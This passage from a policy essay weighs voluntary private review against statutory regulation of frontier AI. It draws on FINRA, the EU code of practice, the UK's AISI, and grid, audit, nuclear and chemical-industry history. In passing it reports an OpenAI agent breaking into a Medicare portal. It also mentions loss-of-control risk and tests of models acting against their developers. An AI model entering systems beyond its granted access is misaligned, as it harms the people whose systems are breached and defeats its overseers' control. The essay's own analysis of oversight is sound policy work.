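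The EU presumes that companies following its harmonised standards meet the legal requirements those standards cover, but the standards remain voluntary. This presumption of conformity saves work for companies and regulators, though a model could pass every test in a standard and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for.

Compulsory membership binds a company to a private body's rules even if it objects to them. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy notes that Congress did not generally require US brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983. Hoefer would make membership of an AI body voluntary at first and leave any requirement to join to a later Congress.

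He also wants any compulsory scheme to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would force lawmakers to look at the results, but companies that disliked the scheme would only have to block one vote to end it. A better version would end the private body's role after five years and leave the duties in place under the agency.

### Whether an AI body modelled on FINRA would be constitutional

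In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine limits all these devices. Congress cannot let private parties bind others unless a public body keeps the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a coal law that let the largest producers set working hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law that let private boards propose coal prices but left the decision to a federal commission. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against a national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

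In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law applies the doctrine to frontier models. He compares refusing to certify a model with expelling a broker from FINRA, since either can shut a company out of its market. In a preliminary 2024 ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that blocked a release on its own authority would face the same objection.

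Frazier thinks the obvious remedy, closer government supervision, would bring back the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government should hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. By 1975 Congress had given the agency much more power to review and rewrite private rules. Frazier expects the role of an AI body with a broad mandate to grow in the same way.

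He would therefore split up the work. Private bodies would do research, write standards, test models and audit companies. A federal agency would decide whether to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release, or would at least review such decisions promptly before they took effect. Congress would set deadlines for the agency and decide whether a model could stay on sale, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal.

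Frazier would also replace the single body with several specialised ones. A cyber body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and a biology body to the health department, while the government's AI testing centre set the capability thresholds and minimum tests. This proposal is less convincing because one frontier model can be dangerous in both fields, so its developer would face several reviews at once. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests of whether models act against their developers' wishes.

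Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Frazier's longer paper. In it, Frazier accepts that the government's limited expertise and slow procedures are a serious argument for delegating to private experts, but says supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

The courts have not ruled out this approach. FINRA changed its expulsion rules after the 2024 decision, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner. A supervised AI body could probably survive a nondelegation challenge if the agency actually reviewed its work.

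A FINRA-like regulator might still face a constitutional challenge. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, and his organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this case in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution prescribes how the government appoints officers who wield executive power, and nobody at FINRA went through that process. Having an agency approve FINRA's rules would not resolve this objection, because it concerns who holds the power.

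Thomas wants a board that the president cannot dismiss, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan objects to this insulation from the president. Frazier's division of labour is safer on both counts, since properly appointed officials would make the coercive decisions. It would also give the president more influence over which models reach the market.

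### Antitrust

Competition law is a bigger problem before the statutory regulator takes over than after. Rival developers restrict competition very little by sharing a test for biological risks, but if they agree that none will release a model until it passes, a customer or an excluded rival could sue. Once a regulator can order the delay, the companies no longer need an agreement.

Thomas suggests that, until then, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Members would be exempt from antitrust liability and would submit their testing guidelines to the government's testing centre for approval. Congress could later create a permanent antitrust exemption for safety work. Either exemption should be narrow. Protection for joint tests and temporary delays is easy to justify, but broader protection could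 help the largest companies write standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU put developers' duties into law first and then used a voluntary code to explain how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the AI Act would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself.

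The duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but they do not get a presumption of conformity, which the act reserves for harmonised standards. The Commission has told companies that do not sign that they may receive more requests for information.

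The code generally requires developers whose models pose systemic risk to let qualified external evaluators test those models. It makes exceptions for a model as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searches properly but finds no qualified evaluator.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could appoint an evaluator who had previously worked at the same company by invitation. The code therefore connects expert practice to law, but it is weak evidence that voluntary review leads to legislation, because the legislation came first.

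### The UK's unfinished path

The UK started with the experts and has not yet added the law. Its Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later took its present name, the AI Security Institute. Shortly before the first change, Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* set out five steps towards a regulator:

1. Coordinate work on model evaluations in the UK and abroad.
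2. Fund outside researchers.
3. Give technical advice that the government has a statutory duty to answer, as it does for climate advice.
4. Review models and carry out inspections.
5. License private companies, if the law comes to require licences.

AISI has made good progress on the first two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world use its evaluation tools and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. AISI also gives grants, and it reviews models, but only with the developers' consent. No statute obliges ministers to respond to its advice. That duty would have been an easy first step to legislate, since it would bind only the government.

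In January 2025 the government agreed that the most powerful models needed legislation and promised to consult on it shortly (Society for Computers and Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). Nearly two years later, AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

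The drawback of this became clear in 2026, when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute might not have prevented the interruption, because American developers would have faced conflicting orders from two governments, but it could have let the UK keep untested models off its market.

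British ministers announced further plans that month. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, though companies could still decline it.

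People who want a regulator disagree about whether AISI should become one. Apollo Research wanted the taskforce to become a regulator, and the campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that AISI would lose the trust of the companies it works with if it had enforcement powers. It suggests that, until a regulator exists, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. People from Anthropic and Meta contributed to the paper but did not necessarily endorse all of it.

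*Guardrails for growth* also calls for a separate regulator and a bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists the regulator's proposed powers, which include pausing high-risk training and prohibiting deployment. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI would protect AISI's access, but the Tony Blair Institute expects a new regulator to take several years to set up. Giving AISI the powers would be quicker. If ministers choose a separate regulator, the law should at least oblige AISI to pass serious findings to whoever can act on them.

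### Foreign and open-weight models

A country can apply a compulsory rule to foreign developers that want to sell there. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who offers one in the EU, and a developer based elsewhere generally has to appoint a representative there. Smaller markets have less leverage. The Tony Blair Institute points out that most AI development happens outside the UK, so a rule that only delays releases in the UK would do little for safety. The institute proposes that the UK accept suitable tests from other countries instead of repeating them.

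Thomas would not let foreign developers vote on the American rules, and their staff could not get security clearance for the most sensitive tests. In the long run he favours an idea from Google's proposal, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. This would require countries to trust one another's reviewers. Frazier expects foreign governments to accept independent evaluation more readily than tests run solely by the US government. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that American allies would accept a body funded by American industry, so independence from the US government may not be enough to win their acceptance.

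Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers may have no reason to apply for approval. Thomas therefore proposes that the supervising agency test these models at public expense for his register of cleared models. A business using a listed model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Without that declaration, the listing would mean little, because anyone with the weights can change the model after the test.

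Individuals could still download unlisted models, and developers cannot recall weights once they publish them, so the check on domestic developers has to come before publication. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

### An illustrative timetable

One law could set out the whole handover in advance, so later stages would not need new votes. In the United States, that law would need either the president's signature or support from both parties. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the majorities reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

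The timetable below is purely an illustration. It counts months from the day the law takes effect.

| Stage | Entry test | Powers | Exit test | Default if the exit test is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary review, months 1 to 12 | The agency has named reviewers with no financial ties to developers | Reviewers test models by consent and send the agency their reports | Every covered developer has submitted a model, and second teams have reproduced the main tests | Stage 2 starts in month 13 anyway |
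| 2. Compulsory access, months 13 to 24 | Stage 1 passed, or month 13 | Developers must submit models 30 days before release or wide internal use; the agency can fine those that refuse | Reviewers find at least 87 of 100 planted flaws | The agency replaces the weakest teams; stage 3 starts in month 25, but agency staff must repeat any test used to justify an order |
| 3. Temporary orders, months 25 to 36 | Stage 2 passed, or month 25 | The agency can delay a release for up to 60 days, and the developer can appeal to a court | The agency has decided nine in ten cases within ten business days | The 60-day limit stays until the agency has met its deadline for six months |
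| 4. Full power, from month 37 | Stage 3 passed | The agency can ban or withdraw a model; reviewers work for it under contract | After five years, the legislature votes on whether to keep the private reviewers | The reviewers' role ends and the agency keeps its powers |

Suppose the reviewers find only 80 of the 100 planted flaws in stage 2. Under Hassabis's approach, review might stay voluntary. Under this proposal, the agency would get its temporary powers on time but would have to confirm the reviewers' results before using them. The reviewers would also examine practice models without planted flaws, since otherwise they could pass by flagging everything.

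In the first two stages, the handover goes ahead even if the test is missed, because a developer could otherwise gain from failing it. In stage 3, a missed test stops the handover, because the agency is now the one that can fail, and a slow agency should not get more power over releases.

A serious incident or a dangerous new capability could start the next stage early. The early start would lapse after six months unless the legislature confirmed it, so that a single event could not permanently change the rules.

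If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in the three years before stage 4. Lawmakers could shorten this period by a year by skipping stage 1 where voluntary review is well established. The US testing centre already has plenty of experience with voluntary review, so an American law could reasonably begin with compulsory access.

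## What happened when other industries moved from private to public oversight

Few industries have moved from private to public oversight on a timetable agreed in advance. In the United States, electric utilities, securities dealers, company auditors and nuclear operators set up private bodies to check their own work. Congress eventually gave legal force to the rules for the grid and securities dealers, and replaced the auditors' system with a public board. The nuclear industry's institute still works alongside a government regulator.

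| Industry | Private oversight | What prompted the change | What followed | Agency already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voluntary standards, 1968 to 2007 | Blackout of August 2003 | Compulsory standards with fines | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
| Securities dealers | Industry code, voluntary from 1935 | Reforms after the crash of 1929, with no single new disaster | A dealers' association registered with the SEC in 1939 | SEC, from 1934 |
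| Company audits | Peer review, 1977 to 2002 | Collapse of Enron and fraud at WorldCom | A public board that inspects auditors | SEC |
| Nuclear power | Industry institute, 1979 onwards | Three Mile Island accident of 1979 | The institute stayed private | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), from 1975 |

### Electricity

Utilities began writing voluntary guides for running connected power grids in 1962. Three years later, a blackout left 30 million people in the north-eastern US states and Ontario without power for up to 13 hours. In June 1968, the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now called NERC (POWER, *Mandatory reliability rules are coming*). NERC wrote reliability criteria but relied on peer pressure to enforce them (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). The pressure had some force because a mistake by one utility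 could cut off its neighbours' power.

In the 1990s utilities began to compete, so those that spent less on reliability could undercut those that spent more. In December 1997 a panel advising NERC recommended turning it into an organisation with an independent board, federal supervision and the power to enforce its standards. The design was based heavily on the SEC's supervision of securities dealers. By February 1999 NERC's board had approved a draft law with broad support from the industry. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed. One of the most contentious questions was how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

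On 14 August 2003, another blackout hit more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary standards and that these violations contributed directly to it. In August 2005 Congress passed the law, using the industry's draft almost word for word.

FERC had mainly regulated energy markets until then, so it had to create an office for reliability and write new rules. It certified NERC in July 2006 and approved 83 of 107 proposed standards in March 2007, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007). Utilities could face penalties from 18 June 2007, as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* records. That was nearly four years after the blackout and nine and a half years after the panel's recommendation. NERC's president, Rick Sergel, told ElectricNet (2007) that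 voluntary guidelines had worked well "to a point, but they were not enough". NERC enforces the standards under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce them itself.

The years of voluntary standards still helped, because they gave FERC many finished standards it could approve. NERC's timeline shows that its revised voluntary standards took effect in April 2005, four months before the law passed. These made up most of the 102 standards NERC first submitted to FERC. The EU had no comparable set of finished standards for high-risk AI and had to postpone its rules.

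The effect of compulsory standards on the grid's reliability is harder to judge. No American blackout since has been as large as the one in 2003, but only two reached that scale in the forty years before the law, so the comparison shows little. The standards also left gaps. After a freeze in 2011, investigators recommended that power plants prepare for cold weather, but no compulsory national standard required it by February 2021, when a similar freeze cut power to more than four million homes and businesses in Texas.

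Enforcement also had to change. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, call the early approach "rigorous to a fault" because even minor violations generated so much paperwork. NERC later concentrated on the violations that posed the most risk. An AI regulator might need a similar change, particularly if it had few people who could tell a dangerous fault from a trivial one.

### Securities dealers

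The securities industry had a legally backed code before it had a voluntary one. Dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges wrote a code of conduct in 1933 under a New Deal law. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1935, but some dealers maintained the code voluntarily. The Maloney Act of 1938 then let dealers form associations that could discipline their members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the next year.

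Dealers did not have to join NASD, but its rules barred members from giving outsiders the trade discounts they could offer one another. A non-member therefore had to pay the public's price for shares that its rivals bought more cheaply. A voluntary AI body would need a comparable benefit to attract reluctant developers. Thomas suggests eligibility for federal contracts, which might be enough for companies that want government business.

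The SEC's supervision did not prevent capture. NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where its members made their money. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which benefited dealers at their customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its market, and NASD separated its regulatory arm from the exchange. That arm merged with the New York Stock Exchange's in 2007 to form FINRA.

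Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because they had the dealers' quotes. Outside researchers could not do the same for an AI model that a company uses only internally. FINRA now has more public governors than industry ones, though Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift a board's priorities.

### Company audits

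In 1977, after criticism in Congress, the accounting profession began having audit firms review one another's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews, but it depended on the profession for funding and could not discipline a firm.

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. A month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a peer review by its rival Deloitte. The Public Oversight Board soon voted to dissolve itself in protest at the SEC chairman's plans for a replacement. Reform lost momentum in the spring but regained it in June, when the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported about $3.8 billion in expenses. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Only three members of Congress voted against the final version.

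The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine auditors or bar them from the work. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. At most two of the five members may be certified accountants, which limits the profession's influence. Listed companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut off the board's funding. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that proved so harmful in the Gujarat experiment.

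Some evidence suggests that the inspections improved audits. Several countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, which let the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compare foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. In a 2016 study, he found that the auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

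The board also had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. Former board employees who had joined the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Hassabis's standards body would face the same risk, because it plans to write secret tests and its testers could easily get jobs at AI companies.

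### Nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, led to more private oversight. When a reactor there partly melted down in March 1979, the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had existed for four years. That December, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. INPO grades the plants but keeps its reports confidential. Chief executives hear one another's grades at private meetings, and INPO relies partly on embarrassment to get them to improve their plants.

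INPO can also turn to a regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then twice given the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The paper draws on work by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition among them.

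American reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO may deserve some credit, though the NRC had also tightened its rules, and plants had gained new owners and decades of experience. Both INPO and the NRC missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

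Frontier AI also has few companies, and a disaster at one of them would hurt the others' reputations. But AI developers compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did, and no American agency has the kind of authority over them that the NRC has over nuclear plants. If METR sent CAISI a worrying report about a developer, CAISI could not shut anything down.

### Disasters, plans and existing agencies

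The electricity and audit laws followed disasters, but the details of the electricity law came from a plan drafted in 1999. Without that draft, Congress would have had to settle the dispute over state and federal authority while also dealing with the blackout. The Maloney Act shows that lawmakers can act without a new disaster, although the crash of 1929 and the Depression had already made financial reform popular.

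The electricity draft was still suitable six years later because it described an institution and left the technical standards to NERC, and because the grid changed slowly. An AI bill drafted today could remain suitable for as long if it set out who would make decisions and how they could be appealed, but a list of tests or a fixed compute threshold would soon need replacing.

All four industries already had a federal agency with relevant powers before the change. Even so, FERC took about 22 months after the law passed to make its first standards enforceable, and it had a private body ready to help. The cases therefore offer little evidence about how to create a regulator from nothing, which is closer to what the United States would have to do for frontier AI.

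### The Responsible Care studies

The chemical industry offers better statistical evidence on private oversight because the government collects data on each plant's pollution. American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion had turned against them, partly because of a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

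Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

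King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others in the same branch of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size

Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names or polluted more than their peers. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. To rule out lasting differences between companies, King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Companies still appeared to improve more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This second test relied on few changes in membership, which grew only from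 130 companies to 160. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed their progress.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved even faster than members. The association could still have cited its members' lower emissions as proof of success. The same mistake would be easy to make in AI if developers that agreed to outside review released safer models each year for reasons unrelated to the review.

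Later studies found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to account for which companies chose to join. It concluded that the programme made members' pollution worse, a stronger claim than King and Lenox made. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years, found that the programme reduced accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages a company's own plant, while its pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, voluntary AI standards would work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and worst against harm to people outside the company.

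The programme's critics had hoped that outside checks would improve it. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 all members needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

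These results are discouraging for anyone who expects audits to fix weak self-regulation. The certifiers checked whether a company had a sound management system but set no limit on its pollution. Google's proposed audits of developers' own safety frameworks would have a similar weakness.

King became more positive about the programme after it changed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. Shareholders would gain from that whether or not the plants were any safer, and a reassured public could also stop asking for laws.

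### Whether private rules displace public ones

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes change support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

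*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found, in contrast, that news of companies changing their practices could increase support for a law requiring those practices. This effect appeared across two studies but depended on people's politics. The findings may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the companies' own. A voluntary programme could make it easier to pass a law requiring what the programme already requires, but harder to pass a stricter one.

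If that is right, the terms of voluntary AI review could become the most that a legislature is willing to require. Most leading American developers have already signed the White House Accord, which lets auditors' findings stay private. The polls in which Americans backed compulsory testing were taken before the accord, so they cannot show whether it has made people less interested in a law.

Private action can also slow lawmaking without changing anyone's opinion. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), which uses a mathematical model of how companies, activists and regulators interact, concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A regulator may sensibly wait to see whether companies will regulate themselves, and the companies may also wait.

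The electricity industry is a partial counterexample, since NERC campaigned for a law to replace its voluntary system. Its members suffered directly when a neighbour cut corners. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that an industry as a whole is often harmed when it fails to regulate itself. A company may then want a law that makes its rivals do their share. Some AI developers have asked for federal rules, though they may also hope to avoid stricter state laws.

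### Famous cases and the differences in AI

The four histories are well known partly because something dramatic happened in most of them. Suppose 100 industries set up private oversight, ten later had a disaster, and Congress passed laws for four of those ten. Someone who studied only those four would conclude that private oversight always fails and that disasters always lead to laws. To find out how often each happens, researchers would have to list private programmes as they started and follow all of them, including uneventful ones such as the film industry's ratings board, which has stayed private since 1968.

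Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose in industries that people thought were unsafe or unable to control themselves. Generalising from chemicals to industries that the public trusts is therefore risky. This matters less for AI, since few Americans expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own.

A bigger difference is how quickly AI is improving. At a four-month doubling time, METR's time horizon would double twice in the eight months between Enron's bankruptcy and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and about 11 times in the 46 months between the 2003 blackout and the first enforceable grid standards. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but regulators who learned from one AI accident could be supervising very different models by the time they could enforce any rules.

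AI failures are also harder to see than blackouts. Fifty million people knew about the 2003 blackout as soon as their lights went out, and investigators traced it to specific causes, including power lines that had touched overgrown trees. OpenAI was slow to notice even its own agent's Medicare break-in. Auditing is more like AI in this respect, because Enron's accounts looked sound to most investors until shortly before it collapsed. Where failures are hard to see, a long period without an obvious disaster is weak evidence that private oversight is working.

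## The case for a public agency with legal power from the start

Some advocates of AI regulation would skip the voluntary stage rather than wait for a disaster to show whether it works. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, asks who decides when and how companies deploy AI models. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides, because it can ignore the reviewer.

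Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, thinks self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, explain why FINRA's history supports this view. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, builds on nearly a century of securities regulation, and is supervised by the SEC. An AI body set up before any AI statute would have no such laws to enforce. This is a strong argument against the companies' planned Standards Authority, but a much weaker one against Thomas's design, which includes a statute and a supervising agency.

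Competition is another reason to doubt voluntary promises. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while its competitors moved ahead. If a company that stresses safety gives up a promise once keeping it puts it at a disadvantage, others may also abandon promises to accept outside review.

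In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) objects that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told a Senate hearing in July that the dangers were "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime", according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Interim review is stricter than self-certification because outsiders run the tests, but they can do so only if the developer gives them access.

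### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei also wants binding rules now, though he used to think it was too early for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that later laws could be based on evidence. He thinks this evidence has now arrived, above all in Claude Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity, so he accepts gradual introduction but believes its first stage is over.

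Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Developers above a compute threshold would have to let a qualified third party test their models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable, but could not use this power for any other purpose. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected, but the government would make the final decision.

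Compulsory review is a firmer part of Anthropic's detailed proposal than the power to block releases "from Day 1" that Axios described. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would give large developers six months after a law's enactment to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. Anthropic also lists several ways to block or deter dangerous models, but says policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model".

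One of the options would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. It could act only if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the developer's or evaluator's report found a significant risk of catastrophe. If a qualified evaluator with good access cleared a model, and government testers then found that it could help someone make a dangerous virus, the agency could not stop the release on the testers' findings alone. This would protect developers from hostile officials, but it would make the agency's power depend on the judgement of private parties.

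The aviation comparison also has limits. An aircraft design changes slowly, while a developer can change a model or its tools within days. And legal power alone doesn't guarantee an independent check. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, including at Boeing, whose 737 MAX it approved before two crashes killed 346 people.

### A blueprint that puts government first

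The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants government staff to do the checking from the start. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The rules would apply to models used internally as well as released ones, so they would have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal if OpenAI had trained it on that scale.

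The government would set minimum standards for the safety framework each developer must publish. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance, and whether the framework is good enough, which ARI calls adequacy. For example, if a developer promised to test its safeguards once a year, examiners would check that it had done so and judge whether once a year was enough. Private verifiers could eventually help with compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. Google's proposed audits would at first check only compliance.

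ARI would bring in private verifiers in three phases, separately for each type of risk:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. The government and an accredited verifier chosen by the developer both examine each developer.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine each developer, which chooses one of them while the government assigns the other.

A later phase would begin only after the regulator certified that enough good verifiers existed. Even in the third phase, the government would do some of the examinations itself, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work.

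ARI expects the government to need help more with the volume of work than with its difficulty, but the second phase would not reduce that volume. If the law covered six developers and ARI's five types of risk, each round would need 30 examinations. The government would do all 30 in phase one and again in phase two, when verifiers would also do the same 30. Its workload would not fall until phase three. Phase two would give the government 30 pairs of results to compare, which could expose a careless or lenient verifier before anyone relied on its work.

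The third phase would also make verifiers less dependent on individual clients. If three verifiers shared six developers and every developer needed two verifiers, each verifier would have four clients instead of two, so losing one would cost it a quarter of its income instead of half. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer and route all fees through a fund run by the regulator.

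Hassabis proposed the reverse order, in which private reviewers would prove their methods before gaining legal force. ARI's private reviewers would work under an existing legal regime and have to prove themselves before taking over any of the government's work. Anthropic's framework falls between the two proposals.

| | Hassabis | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Industry-funded body | Private evaluators | Government examiners |
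| Can a developer refuse review at first? | Yes | No, once six months have passed | No |
| Power to stop a release at first | None | Depends on the option lawmakers choose | Government, with court review |
| Planned change | Review becomes compulsory | Government evaluators could supplement or replace private ones | Private verifiers take over some compliance checks |
| If the change never happens | Review stays voluntary | Private review stays compulsory | Government keeps doing all the checks |

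The last row is the best argument for ARI's order. If the private market fails to develop, the public still has a reviewer with legal power. Its weakness is that it depends on Congress passing the law and the government finding enough examiners, while Hassabis's first stage needs neither.

### Cantwell's framework

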